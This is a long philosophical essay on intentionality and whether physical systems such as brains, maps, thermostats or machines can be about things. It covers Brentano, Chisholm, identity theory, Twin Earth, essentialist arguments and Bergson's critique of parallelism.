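# Intentionality in physical systems and representation in machines

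## What is aboutness, and why is it hard to find in matter?

Intentionality, as philosophers use the word, is the property of being about something, or directed at something. Someone who believes that Vienna is in Austria has a belief about Vienna, even if they are in Buenos Aires or last heard the city's name years ago. Hopes, fears, memories and perceptions are also about things, and so, in their own way, are sentences, maps and photographs. Most things, however, are not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of an iceberg in *Intentionality* (1987), noting that it isn't about anything even though a belief can be about icebergs. A brain is a physical thing too, and it is not obvious which of its physical properties could make one of its states be about a city.

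The belief has a content and a vehicle. Its content is what it represents as being so, that Vienna is in Austria, and this determines the conditions under which the belief is true. Its vehicle is the physical state or object that carries the content. In a believer, the vehicle is presumably some lasting arrangement of connections in the brain. In an atlas it is ink, and in a spoken sentence it is a pattern of sound. One content can have many vehicles, and a vehicle need not resemble what it represents, just as the word "Vienna" does not resemble the city. This distinction leaves open what sort of thing a content is. In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, a philosophical dialogue, Bourget and Mendelovici deliberately keep their definition neutral, so that people who take contents to be ordinary objects, abstract entities or features of minds can disagree about the same thing.

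The term "intentionality" is misleading. It comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming and has no special connection to intending to act. An intention to take the night train to Vienna has intentionality because it is about a journey, but Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats intentions as one example among many, no more essential to the subject than beliefs.

Aboutness also seems to differ from conscious feeling. The American philosopher John Searle, in *The nature of Intentional states* (1983), gives certain kinds of nervousness, elation and undirected anxiety as examples of mental states that are not about anything. Conversely, a person keeps the belief about Vienna while thinking about lunch, even though the belief doesn't feel like anything at that moment. Few philosophers hold that aboutness depends on consciousness, according to Kriegel in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon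 Consciousness?*, though Searle does.

### What an account has to explain

Any account of aboutness must explain four features of thoughts, and each makes it hard to identify aboutness with an ordinary physical relation.

A thought can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if he existed, but the Greeks could worship Zeus and Ponce de León could search for the fountain of youth, though neither Zeus nor the fountain existed. Franz Brentano, who brought the topic into modern discussion, was still puzzling over this in 1911. If one thing is larger than another, or causes another, both things exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. For this reason he suggested calling thought "quasi-relational", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* reprints. Thoughts about nonexistent things still differ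 in what they are about. As a character in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue points out, thinking of Santa Claus as jolly differs from thinking of Pegasus as jolly, though neither exists. Thoughts about real things and thoughts about Santa Claus also guide inference and behaviour alike, so claiming that only the former are relations to their objects looks like a device for saving the theory that thought is a relation.

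A thought can also misrepresent, which means representing something as being so when it is not. This can happen even when every object in question exists, as when someone thinks that Vienna is in Germany. In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm describes a German speaker called Karl who meets a fox and takes it for a dog. The fox caused Karl's state, so if the content of a state were simply whatever causes it, Karl would have been right. Chisholm was answering the logician Rudolf Carnap's proposal that the meaning of Karl's word "Hund" is the condition a thing must meet for Karl to be willing to apply the word to it. The fox meets that condition. The natural repair is to require that Karl *believe* the thing meets the condition, but then the definition relies on belief and can no longer explain it.

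A thought also presents its object under a particular aspect, that is, in one way and not another. Some Greeks thought that Hesperus, which they saw in the evening, and Phosphorus, which they saw in the morning, were two different stars, though both are Venus. A person could therefore believe that Hesperus was shining and deny that Phosphorus was, without making a logical error. Kicking does not depend on aspect. If Lionel Jospin is the prime minister, anyone who kicks Jospin kicks the prime minister, however they think of him.

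Finally, a thought has one content rather than many. A picture of a man walking up a hill fits a man walking backwards down it equally well, an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* takes from Wittgenstein. Someone who thinks of the man climbing is not thereby thinking of a man who backs down the slope. A portrait of Gandhi likewise resembles everybody who looks like Gandhi, and thoughts about Gandhi are not about all those people. (Having one content does not require precision. A wish to meet a fan of some singer is about no fan in particular, but it is still that wish and not the wish to meet the singer.)

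These requirements are hard to meet together, which is part of why the problem has lasted. If descriptions in the thinker's mind pick out the object of a thought, that explains aspect, since "the star that appears in the evening" and "the star that appears in the morning" are different descriptions. But descriptions often also fit things the thought is not about. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is not H2O but some other compound. The description most people could give of water fits both liquids, but people on Earth think about only one of them. Putnam and Saul Kripke concluded that a thought gets its object from a causal connection with the thinker's surroundings. That picks out the right liquid and allows for false beliefs about it, but it doesn't explain aspect, because the same planet caused the Greeks' thoughts about Hesperus and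 their thoughts about Phosphorus.

### Brentano's thesis and Chisholm's version of it

Brentano wanted a criterion to distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of physical science. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he proposed that every mental phenomenon includes an object within itself: in love something is loved, in judgement something is affirmed or denied. He added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." As Speaks notes, the thesis has two parts: everything mental is about something, and everything with aboutness is mental. Itches and pains are possible counterexamples to the first part, and words and maps to the second, which is the part that matters for physical systems.

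Brentano offers less support for scepticism about intentionality in matter than his reputation suggests. As Crane shows in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Brentano used "physical phenomena" to mean appearances, such as experienced colours and sounds, which he thought existed only in the mind. By "intentional inexistence" he meant existence *in* the mental act, and he did not introduce the phrase to explain thoughts about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. He was not asking whether a material thing could have a thought. Crane traces that reading to twentieth-century philosophers, including W. V. Quine and Hartry Field, who were concerned with physicalism in a way Brentano was not.

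The version that these later debates inherited is Chisholm's. He moved the thesis from phenomena to the sentences that describe them, and gave three marks by which a sentence counts as intentional:

- It uses a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing exists or that it does not. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes; "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails, because it requires a tub.
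- It contains a clause, and both the sentence and its denial leave open whether what the clause states is so. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes.
- Replacing a name or description with another for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. They did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, though that was Eisenhower.

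The marks of intentionality are that a state can be about something that doesn't exist, can be wrong, and represents its object in a particular way. None of them establishes whether a state has one content rather than many, which will matter for arguments about what a physical process means.

Chisholm's thesis is that merely physical things can be described without intentional sentences, but describing believing, wanting or perceiving requires either such sentences or special terms that have no use elsewhere. Apparent exceptions on the physical side are easy to paraphrase. Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, had already rewritten "The roof is vulnerable to future hurricanes" as "If there should be future hurricanes, the roof would be damaged". In *Perceiving* he replaces the claim that a cash register "knows" that 7 and 5 are 12 with the claim that pressing the two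 keys produces a slip marked 12, which preserves everything anyone wanted to say about the cash register.

The rewriting keeps failing when it is applied to people. Chisholm considered expectation, which he took to be the simplest case and therefore his opponents' best hope. Jones's expectation of meeting his aunt at the railway station might be defined as a bodily state that her arrival would fulfil or her absence would disrupt, with fulfilment and disruption explained physiologically. But if she arrives and Jones takes her for someone else, his state goes unfulfilled although the expected event has happened. The definition must therefore add that Jones *perceives* her to be his aunt. Even then, if he believes that he is at the bus terminal, he may be surprised to see her, although she is exactly where he expected her to be. So the definition must also include something about what he *believes*.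 Each addition uses another word of the kind that the definition was meant to replace.

This is good evidence that one sort of definition fails, and weaker evidence for any broader conclusion. The marks do not match aboutness exactly. Speaks's example, "The thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River", ascribes aboutness, yet it seems to stay true if we use any other name for the river. Conversely, substitution can fail where no thought is involved. Creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys are the same creatures, but mammals are at risk of heart failure because they have hearts, and replacing "have hearts" with "have kidneys" makes that explanation false. Chisholm also allowed that the expectations of infants and animals might yield to a purely physical description, and that someone might one day build human belief out of those expectations. Until then, he thought, there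 was some justification for siding with Brentano.

### Tree rings, a map, a thermostat and a belief

Maps and printed words are physical and are about things, so they appear to be counterexamples to the claim that nothing physical has aboutness. Defenders of the claim reply that maps only get their aboutness from something else. Four cases illustrate what they mean.

A stump with eighty rings comes from a tree that lived for roughly eighty years. The number of rings varies with the tree's age by natural law, whether or not anyone counts them. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tried to build aboutness out of such correlations, would have called this carrying information. Natural signs are even slightly selective, as thoughts are. A compass carries information about the direction of the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, even though they live in that region, because no law ties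 the bears to the Pole. But this selectivity is limited. If temperature and pressure vary together by law, a thermometer that indicates one also indicates the other, whereas a person can have a belief about temperature and none about pressure. The rings also cannot be wrong, as a belief can. When a drought year leaves no ring, a forester may misjudge the tree's age, but the error is in the forester's judgment rather than in the rings.

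A map can misrepresent a place, for example by putting Vienna on the wrong river or showing an island that never existed. But it represents Vienna only because people draw and read maps by certain conventions, and ink that had spilled into the same shape would represent nothing. The map has derived intentionality, which means that it is about something only because someone uses or interprets it that way. Chisholm quotes John Hospers's comparison of a sentence's meaning to moonlight, which one has to go to the sun to understand.

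The thermostat is harder to classify. A metal strip bends as the room warms and switches the heating off, so its position varies with temperature much as the rings vary with age. A candle held under the strip will switch the heating off even in a cold room. When we call that an error, we seem to be applying the standard of the engineer and the household, who wanted the room warm. Without them, there is only a strip that bends when heated, as it did with the candle. Dretske would still have credited the device with some degree of intentionality, while Chisholm would presumably have treated it as he treated the cash register.

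The belief about Vienna seems to be about Vienna whether or not anyone interprets it. If its aboutness depended on an interpreter, the interpreter's own thought would need a source for its aboutness, and adding another interpreter would only postpone the question. So it seems there must be original intentionality, which is aboutness that a state has without anyone interpreting it. Searle calls this "intrinsic" intentionality, though Dennett denies that there is any sharp line between original and derived intentionality. Calling intentionality original rules out explaining it by someone else's thoughts, but leaves open whether causes, evolution, or something else physical might explain it.

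### Three claims that cannot all be true

With that distinction in hand, the problem fits into three short claims:

1. Thoughts are about things.
2. Thinkers are wholly physical.
3. Nothing physical is about anything.

Aboutness means original intentionality throughout, since otherwise any street map would be a counterexample to the last claim. If thinkers are wholly physical, their thoughts are physical states or events. If nothing physical is about anything, those thoughts are about nothing, and there is no belief about Vienna. Each claim has some support and any two are consistent, so the main positions differ over which one to give up.

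Dualists deny that thinkers are wholly physical. Naturalists hold that some physical states are about things, and must explain how. Eliminativists deny that thoughts are about things, because they think that beliefs and desires, as we ordinarily conceive of them, do not exist.

Chisholm and Quine agreed that nobody can translate talk of belief and desire into terms free of such notions, but they drew different conclusions. Chisholm took this to vindicate Brentano. Quine, who would not give up physicalism, took it to show that talk of belief has no place in serious science. Many philosophers want to avoid both conclusions. Jerry Fodor expressed their view when he wrote that if aboutness is real, "it must really be something else", meaning something a physicist could in principle recognise.

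But the point on which Chisholm and Quine agreed concerns vocabulary, and it does not show that nothing physical is about anything. A property may resist definition in physical terms and still belong to a physical thing. Speaks mentions philosophers who think intentionality is real even though it cannot be analysed. Searle, whom many remember as a critic of thinking machines, also rejects the claim about matter, since he says in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that human and animal intentionality is a product of causal features of the brain. Anyone who wants to keep that claim needs an argument about physical things themselves, beyond the failure of a definition.

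## If a thought is brain activity, must the two share every property?

According to the identity theory of mind, mental states and events are brain states and events, as lightning is an electrical discharge. Suppose that at noon a woman thinks that Paris lies on the Seine, and at the same moment a group of neurons in her brain discharges. On the identity theory, only one event happened, which she would report as a thought and a neuroscientist as a discharge. Critics object that if the thought and the discharge were the same event, they would share every property, yet the thought is about a city and the discharge is not about anything.

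Ullin Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart, who founded the identity theory in the late 1950s, applied it to sensations such as pains and after-images, not to thoughts of this kind. According to the survey *Identity Theories*, all three took believing and wanting to be some kind of ability or tendency, and Feigl called it a glaring category mistake to look for intentionality in the nervous system. David Armstrong later identified beliefs and desires with brain states, and Smart came to agree. Place continued to disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, and compared a belief to a car's horsepower, which is a matter of what the car can do and not a part under the bonnet. The objection about Paris therefore applies to the extended theory. The founders designed their replies for sensations, and not all of those replies carry over.

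### A thing is only what it is

The bluntest version of the objection is that everything is what it is and nothing else, so a neural discharge cannot also be a thought of Paris. Tallis comes close to this in *Against Neural Philosophy Of Mind* when he complains that accepting the neural theory means imagining that "two quite different things are the same thing".

The law of identity is that x = x, so the discharge is the discharge and the thought is the thought. The law leaves open whether the discharge is the thought. To rule that out, a critic must add that the thought is not the discharge, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The same reasoning would show that a cloud cannot be a mass of water droplets because a cloud is a cloud.

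The identity theorist's claim resembles the discovery that Hesperus is Phosphorus, rather than a statement of the form "x = x". Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, adds that talk of correlation assumes there are two distinct things. A detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with himself.

The critic may mean that "thought" and "discharge" have different meanings. They do, but Place argued in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* that words with different meanings can refer to the same thing. "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but we have to look at the table to find out whether "his table is an old packing case" is true. "Table" and "packing case" have unconnected meanings, yet here they refer to one piece of furniture. Place thought people are tempted to infer two things from two meanings because the inference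 usually works. It fails mainly where people can seldom make both sorts of observation at once. For example, a cloud looks like fleece from a distance, but someone close enough to see its droplets is surrounded by fog and can no longer see the cloud's shape.

None of this shows that the woman's thought *is* a discharge, and Place did not think that a perfect correlation would show it either. The tides keep step with the phases of the moon, yet a record of the tides is not a record of the moon's phases. We treat lightning and the motion of electric charges as one event because the theory of the charges explains why people report seeing a flash. By that standard, a neuroscientist would have to explain what the woman says and does when she thinks of Paris, and presumably also why it is Paris that she is thinking of. The law of identity does not do that work, and it does not show that the work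 must fail. (Henri Bergson's charge that parallelism, the view that a brain state is equivalent to the mental state that goes with it, contradicts itself is a separate argument.)

### The argument from indiscernibility

A better argument uses the indiscernibility of identicals, a principle many philosophers call Leibniz's Law. *Almost Indiscernible Objects and The Suspect Strategy* gives the formula used here as premise 1, which in symbols is x = y → ∀F(Fx → Fy), where F ranges over properties.

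1. If x = y, then every property of x is a property of y.
2. The woman's thought at noon is about Paris, and it is true.
3. No brain process is about anything, and none is true or false.
4. Therefore, her thought is not a brain process.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Identity theorists can't easily reject premise 1, since they rely on it. Smart had to say that if a sensation is a brain process and the process is between someone's ears, the sensation is between their ears too, however odd that sounds. *The Principle of the Indiscernibility of Identicals Requires No Restrictions* argues that the principle in premise 1 has no exceptions. Eliminativists would reject premise 2. Anyone else who holds that the thought is a brain process has to reject premise 3.

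Premise 3 applies to brains the claim that nothing physical is about anything. The principle of indiscernibility does not support this premise, and a physicalist can use the principle to argue against it: the woman's thought is about Paris, and her thought is a brain process, so at least one brain process is about Paris. Which way to argue depends on which premise has better support. Smart defends the identity on grounds of simplicity. He thought that rejecting it would require basic laws of nature linking billions of neurons to something non-physical, and he compared accepting such laws with accepting Philip Gosse's theory that God created the earth in about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. But he admitted that this was largely a confession of faith, and simplicity decides the matter only if there is no good argument against the identity, so it matters how well critics can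 defend premise 3.

### Differences that do not count

Many of the differences people cite between thoughts and brain processes don't show that the two are distinct. Some come from confusing a thought's content, which is what it is about, with its vehicle, which is what carries that content. Tallis points out that nothing in the visual cortex is red when someone sees a red tomato. Place called this sort of reasoning the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of treating a description of how things look as a description of objects on an inner screen. Someone who reports a green after-image is having the kind of experience that people normally have when they look at a green patch of light, and the experience itself isn't green. Likewise, a thought of Paris doesn't contain bridges, so the absence of bridges among the neurons doesn't show that the thought is something other than brain activity.

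Other differences concern what people know. The woman knows that she is thinking of Paris and may know nothing about neurons. Smart notes that Aristotle believed the brain was for cooling the body, yet could still talk accurately about his sensations. To infer that his sensations were not brain processes is to commit what logicians call the masked-man fallacy, as in "I know who my father is, I don't know who the masked man is, so the masked man is not my father." In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, a visitor knows that the professor of anatomy hiccups in lectures but not that the dean does, although the professor is the dean. Polger explains in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* that reports of knowledge and belief are opaque contexts, where replacing one name with another for the same thing can make a true statement false, as in Chisholm's example of Eisenhower. The visitor's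 ignorance therefore doesn't show that the professor has a property the dean lacks.

Other statements merely sound strange. Smart considered the objection that a molecular movement in the brain can be swift or slow, straight or circular, but an experience of yellow cannot. He answered that nobody has yet given these words a use for experiences, and that we could adopt one. A physicalist can treat "that discharge was true" the same way, as a phrase speakers have had no occasion to use.

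That last answer shows that a phrase can sound wrong without being false, but a new way of talking wouldn't by itself make a discharge true of anything. The masked-man fallacy doesn't undermine the numbered argument either. Suppose the woman's thought at noon was also the thought that made her miss her stop. If the thought at noon was true, so was the one that made her miss her stop, whatever anybody knows about them. Replacing one name for Paris with another inside the report of her thought may change whether the report is true, but we can safely replace one name for the thought itself with another. Truth and aboutness are features of the thought, so the critic can fairly ask whether the brain process has them. The comparison with lightning doesn't help, since lightning isn't about anything under either description.

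Opaque contexts also seem to produce counterexamples to the principle itself. Some Greeks believed that Hesperus was shining and did not believe that Phosphorus was. If "believed by those Greeks to be shining" stood for a property of the planet, Venus would both have it and lack it, and premise 1 would be false. Barz (2008), in *The real trouble with intentionality*, argues that the whole problem of aboutness is a logical one, how to save the indiscernibility of identicals from such apparent counterexamples. For Barz, aboutness poses no challenge to a naturalistic view of the world, and the project of naturalising it is misconceived. A common solution to the logical problem is to deny that the phrase stands for a property of the planet, because whether it applies depends on how one names the planet.

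Barz is right that there is a logical problem, and a critic of physicalism who argues from what people know about their thoughts faces it. His claim that there is no other problem is less plausible. In Chisholm's example, Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, and his mistake does not depend on the animal having two names. A complete logic of belief reports would still not explain what made his state represent a dog.

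### Paper that is also money

The most useful reply to premise 3 is that a physical object can have some of its properties because of its relations to other things. A banknote is worth ten euros because of who issued it and what people will accept it for, so examining its fibres and ink alone won't reveal its value. We don't conclude from this that the money is a separate object from the paper. The claim "paper has no purchasing power" is true only of paper considered apart from these relations, so it is false of the banknote.

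"No brain process is about anything" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that a brain process, apart from its causes, history and surroundings, is about nothing, which many physicalists accept. The argument requires the stronger claim that no brain process is about anything even when these are taken into account. Tallis holds that being true, false or justified does not apply to causal events in the material world "per se", and an identity theorist can agree with that qualified claim.

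A written word is closer to a thought than money is. In *The Essence of the Mental*, Buchanan and Grzankowski discuss the inscription "cat", a physical mark that represents cats because of its history and use, and that could have represented tables or nothing at all. Critics will fairly answer that a word, like a map, has only derived intentionality, which limits what the analogy can prove. Still, many physical relations don't depend on people. A hollow in the desert is a meteor crater because of what made it, even if no one has ever seen it. Causal and functional theories try to settle whether some such relation could give a state its content. The analogy shows only that something that isn't about anything by itself can still be about something.

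Some philosophers doubt that aboutness is a relation between a thought and its object. In the dialogue by Bourget and Mendelovici, a speaker named Abstractus grants that he stands in many relations to Justin Bieber, such as living on the same planet, but denies that thinking about Bieber consists in any relation to the actual singer. If he is right, a physicalist cannot say that a brain state is about Bieber simply because it is related to him. The physicalist could still say that the state owes its content to its history or its role in the brain's activity, and thoughts about Zeus call for some such account anyway, because Zeus does not exist.

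Tallis also defends premise 3 more directly. Thoughts use general terms such as "lion", which group many things into a class, and he argues that the physical world contains no classes and that no brain event has this generality. But the word "lion" on a page is a single patch of ink, and it applies to every lion. Its content is general even though the mark itself is particular. The woman's thought is also a single event, with a date and an owner. If being particular kept a brain event from having general content, it would keep a non-physical event from having it too. Tallis would presumably reply that ink has general content only because conscious readers give it that content. That may be so, but the argument would then rest on a claim about consciousness rather than on generality.

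### Types, tokens and constitution

"Thoughts are brain processes" can mean several things, and different arguments apply to different meanings. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s example, a telegram reading "love and love and love" contains two words if one counts types and five if one counts tokens. Type identity is the claim that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that thinking that Paris lies on the Seine is the same pattern of neural activity in everybody who thinks it. Token identity is the claim that each particular mental event is a particular brain event, though two people's thoughts of Paris may be brain events with little in common. Type identity implies token identity, but not the other way round.

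Constitution is a looser relation than identity. A lump of clay makes up a statue, but if someone squashes the statue, the lump survives and the statue does not. By the indiscernibility of identicals, the statue is therefore not the lump. Place preferred to say that consciousness consists of brain processes, while Smart insisted on strict identity. *Identity Theories* notes that identity holds in both directions but constitution does not, since a cloud consists of droplets but the droplets do not consist of a cloud.

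The numbered argument concerns one particular thought, so if it succeeded, it would refute token identity, and type identity with it. It would not show that the thought is non-physical. Someone who thinks that brain activity constitutes thoughts could accept all four lines and remain a physicalist, just as one can deny that a statue is identical to a lump of clay and still hold that it is made entirely of clay. To rule out that position, a critic would have to show that nothing made wholly of matter can be about anything, which is a stronger claim than premise 3.

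An older objection applies only to type identity. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that an octopus can feel pain although its brain differs greatly from a mammal's, so pain cannot be one kind of brain state. This argument turned most philosophers against type identity, but Polger finds the evidence for it weak. The argument requires evidence that octopuses and humans have the same kind of pain, and that the underlying processes differ in kind. The obvious differences between the animals do not establish the second point, since very different animals might have the same kind of neuron.

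### Twins with matching brains

Putnam's distant planet, Twin Earth, raises a more serious difficulty. Its rivers contain a different liquid, which he calls XYZ. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, used the case to argue that meanings are not in the head. The passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader* is set in 1750, before anyone could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and Putnam lets the reader suppose that they are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Even so, Oscar1's word "water" applies to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ.

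Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he described the two men as being in the same psychological state. Many philosophers have since extended his conclusion to beliefs. Oscar1's thought that water quenches thirst is true only if H2O quenches thirst, while the truth of Oscar2's thought depends on whether XYZ does. If we ignore the fact that brains contain water and suppose that the two men's brains match, their thoughts differ in content even though their brain states are of the same type.

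If that is right, it refutes the claim that thinking about water is a type of brain state, because Oscar2 is in a state of that type and isn't thinking about water. It doesn't refute token identity. In the same way, a perfect forgery and a genuine banknote may match fibre for fibre though only one is money, but each is still a piece of paper. The case doesn't favour dualism either, since the two men differ physically in their surroundings. One has spent his life drinking H2O and the other XYZ. A defender of type identity could say that thinking about water is a wider physical type that includes the thinker's surroundings, but the theory would then no longer be about the brain alone.

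### Could this thought have been about something else?

Tyler Burge turned considerations of this kind against token identity. He takes a single neural event and asks what would have happened if its causes in the distant environment had been different. The same neural event, he argues, could still have occurred. But "mental events are different events if they have different representational contents", so a different thought would have occurred in place of the original. The neural event could therefore exist without the original thought, so the two are not identical. Saul Kripke had argued similarly that a particular pain could not have existed without hurting, whereas the brain state that goes with it apparently could have.

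Buchanan and Grzankowski reduce the two arguments to one pattern. The first premise is that every particular representational state represents essentially, meaning that it could not exist without representing. The second is that no brain state represents essentially. It follows that no representational state is a brain state.

This relies on the fact that identical things are necessarily identical, which one can derive from premise 1. Necessarily, a is identical with a. Suppose that a = b. Then b has every property that a has, including being necessarily identical with a. So, necessarily, a = b. Smart and the other early identity theorists called the identity of thoughts with brain activity contingent because discovering it took investigation. Polger explains that since Kripke, identity theorists have usually separated contingency from the need for investigation, since investigation may be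 the only way to discover something that could not have been otherwise. They must therefore accept that if the discharge could have occurred without the thought, even in circumstances that never arise, the two are not identical.

The essentialist argument does not depend on premise 3. Burge can allow that the brain event has some connection with content, as long as it could have lacked that connection. The reply from relations makes this possibility hard to deny, because a state that is about water because of its surroundings could have had different surroundings. Polger reports the complaint that Kripke begs the question by assuming that the brain state could occur without the pain. This complaint has less force against Burge, since physicalists who explain content by outside causes themselves assume that the brain event could occur without its content.

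One way out is to deny that a thought has its content essentially. Fred Feldman made this reply about pain, and Buchanan and Grzankowski consider how to apply it to content. A belief about Oscar must be about Oscar, but it doesn't follow that the event that is in fact someone's belief about Oscar could not have been about somebody else or about nothing. Similarly, a dean must hold an academic office, yet the woman who is dean might have become a plumber. Buchanan and Grzankowski find this unconvincing. They suggest that if we ask directly whether someone's belief that Carla snores could have been that same belief without being about Carla, the answer is plainly no. That seems right as a report of how people talk, but people ordinarily pick out beliefs by their content. They would probably give the same answer even if the underlying event had its content only by accident, so the intuition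 is weaker evidence than the argument needs.

Richard Boyd accepts the argument but denies that it is a problem for physicalists. He says they should care whether brain states compose mental states or merely accompany them, and a thought can consist of brain activity without being identical to it. Buchanan and Grzankowski agree about composition but think Boyd hasn't explained which physical thing the statue is, if everything is physical and the statue is not the lump.

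Their own answer begins with an object that has five independent properties, two essentially and three by accident. They argue that it would be arbitrary to accept this object but deny that the same place also holds one with three of the properties essentially and two by accident. Anyone who takes essences seriously should therefore accept that a great many objects occupy the same place and share their matter, but differ in what they could survive losing. Let n be the neural state and F whatever physical property makes n represent that Oscar snores, such as having the function of tracking Oscar's snoring. The state n has F by accident. They propose that the belief is another object in the same place, "n-qua-F", which has F essentially. They see no reason to fear that the extra objects will bring extra causes, since a chair and the array of particles that makes it up each weigh eight pounds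 but don't weigh sixteen together.

This proposal preserves token identity, but the physical thing identified with the thought is no longer the plain brain state of the original theory. Readers who want to posit fewer entities may prefer to accept constitution instead of strict identity. Either way, the essentialist argument does not establish that thoughts are non-physical. Buchanan and Grzankowski's defence also assumes that physical states have mental properties, if only accidentally. They do not argue for this assumption directly, but they point out that anyone who rejects it must hold that whatever has thoughts is not a physical thing, which even most present-day dualists do not hold.

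## Did Bergson show that a brain cannot produce a representation of the world?

In attacking the idea that brains produce thought, the French philosopher Henri Bergson (1859–1941) targeted parallelism, his name for the view that a brain state is equivalent to the mental state that goes with it. This view is broader than the identity theory, and his argument against it does not rely on the indiscernibility of identicals. In a 1904 paper, reprinted in English in *Mind-Energy* (1920), he imagines a superhuman intelligence that can watch the atoms moving in a person's brain and knows how to translate what it sees into mental states. If parallelism is true, this intelligence could read off everything in that person's consciousness. An identity theorist would accept this, but so would someone who thinks consciousness is a by-product of the brain, and so would a dualist who thinks that mind and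 brain are distinct but their states always correspond.

Sampaio, in *What is Matter?*, traces the doctrine to Descartes, who separated mind from body and only hinted at an equivalence between their states. His followers made it explicit, and it passed from them into nineteenth-century physiology. Bergson thought it was an excellent rule for research because it discouraged physiologists from giving up too early. He objected when people asserted it as a fact, and he thought he could show that this claim was absurd.

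### The brain as one image among others

Bergson's first argument depends on an unusual use of the word "image". In *Matter and Memory* (1896), an image is more than what an idealist calls a representation and less than what a realist calls a thing. George Berkeley held that a red cup exists only for a mind, while Descartes held that it exists outside the mind but consists of extension, with no redness in it. Someone who has read neither philosopher supposes that the cup is red and stays red in a closed cupboard. The cup as this person conceives it is an image in Bergson's sense. For Bergson, matter is the sum of such images, and the brain is one of them.

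The argument then runs as follows:

1. The brain, and any disturbance that travels through it, is part of the material world.
2. If a disturbance in the brain produced the images of external things, it would have to contain them in some way. The representation of the whole material universe would then be contained in the movement of some molecules.
3. But the material world is not part of the brain.
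4. So the brain cannot be the condition on which the image of the universe depends.

In the first chapter of *Matter and Memory*, Bergson uses a thought experiment to support his claim that a brain cannot produce a representation of the world. If the material world vanished, the brain would vanish with it, but if only the brain vanished, the picture of the world would lose an "insignificant detail".

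The second step is the weak one. A map of Austria can hang on a wall in Vienna. Its vehicle, the paper, is a tiny part of the country, but the map's content covers the whole country, and the paper doesn't have to contain any mountains. The disappearing brain doesn't help the argument either, because it shows that the mountains don't depend on anyone's brain, which no physicalist denies. Physicalists say that a person's *representation* of the mountains depends on that person's brain, and if the brain vanished, the representation might well vanish too.

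Bergson can resist this only because he holds that the mountain someone sees and the mountain itself are the same image. But that is the point in dispute, and commentators have accused him of begging the question. Murayama, in *Bergson's Arguments for Matter as Images in Matter and Memory*, accepts that the argument presupposes Bergson's theory of matter, but denies that Bergson meant it to prove the theory. On this reading, Bergson wanted to remove a prejudice that someone who accepts the theory can still hold, that the brain has a special power other images lack. His likely opponent was Arthur Schopenhauer, who wrote that material things exist only as they have passed through the brain's machinery. If the brain is itself a material thing, Schopenhauer's view implies that a part of the world produces the whole, and Bergson's objection is fair. The objection doesn't apply to a physicalist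 who thinks that brains make representations and that mountains existed before brains did.

Murayama finds another argument in the same chapter that does not beg the question in this way. Its premise is that movement produces only movement. If the brain has only physical properties, as scientific realists suppose, it can receive, pass on or block movements but can never produce the red that someone sees. Hobbes and Locke had already used the principle, and Murayama compares the difficulty to what philosophers now call the explanatory gap between any description of neurons and what an experience is like. That is a serious problem, but it concerns how experience feels. Words in black ink can describe a red cup without being red or producing any red. So even if Bergson is right that physical movements cannot generate colour as we experience it, he needs another argument to show that they cannot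 represent a coloured thing.

### The cup in two vocabularies

In the 1904 paper, Bergson tries to show that parallelism contradicts itself whichever account of matter its defenders prefer. His argument does not require the reader to accept the theory of images.

Suppose a woman looks at a red cup and a lamp. Light from them reaches her retinas, and the optic nerves carry a disturbance to the visual centres of her brain. A parallelist says that this disturbance, not the cup and lamp themselves, determines what she experiences, so she would notice nothing if a magician removed the objects and kept her brain as it was.

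Bergson first considers idealism, by which he means the view that matter has nothing in it beyond what appears, or could appear, to a consciousness. On this view, the cup and lamp are exactly what they appear to be. So are the brain, which a surgeon could see, and its moving atoms, which contain no hidden powers. The brain is then a small part of a single field of appearances that includes all these things. To say that it is equivalent to the whole field is to say that a part is the whole.

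Bergson's realist thinks that a reality lies behind appearances, with powers they don't show, and that the boundaries we see between objects reflect our way of perceiving. Nothing in that reality stands alone, because science keeps reducing the properties of each body to its relations with others. The woman's brain is in its present state because the cup and lamp are acting on it, so removing them would also remove that state. Her experience therefore corresponds to the brain and objects together. A parallelist who attributes it to the brain alone is claiming, as Bergson puts it, that "a relation between two terms is the equivalent of one of them".

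He thinks parallelism sounds reasonable because people switch between the two descriptions without noticing. They treat the brain as an idealist would when they separate it from its surroundings along its visible outline. Then they treat it as a realist would, as a thing with hidden powers, when they suppose that it can call up the cup. Memory encourages the switch because the cup may be gone when the woman remembers it, while her body is still there, so it is natural to suppose that her body holds the power to bring the cup back.

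In the idealist half of his argument, Bergson overlooks the key that he gave the superhuman intelligence in his own statement of the thesis. With a key, someone can learn about a large thing from a much smaller one, even when the smaller one is part of it. A book's index, for example, is part of the book and corresponds entry by entry to the rest. An idealist could likewise hold that some law pairs each arrangement of atoms in the small patch with one arrangement of the whole field. That law might be mysterious, but it would not make the part identical with the whole.

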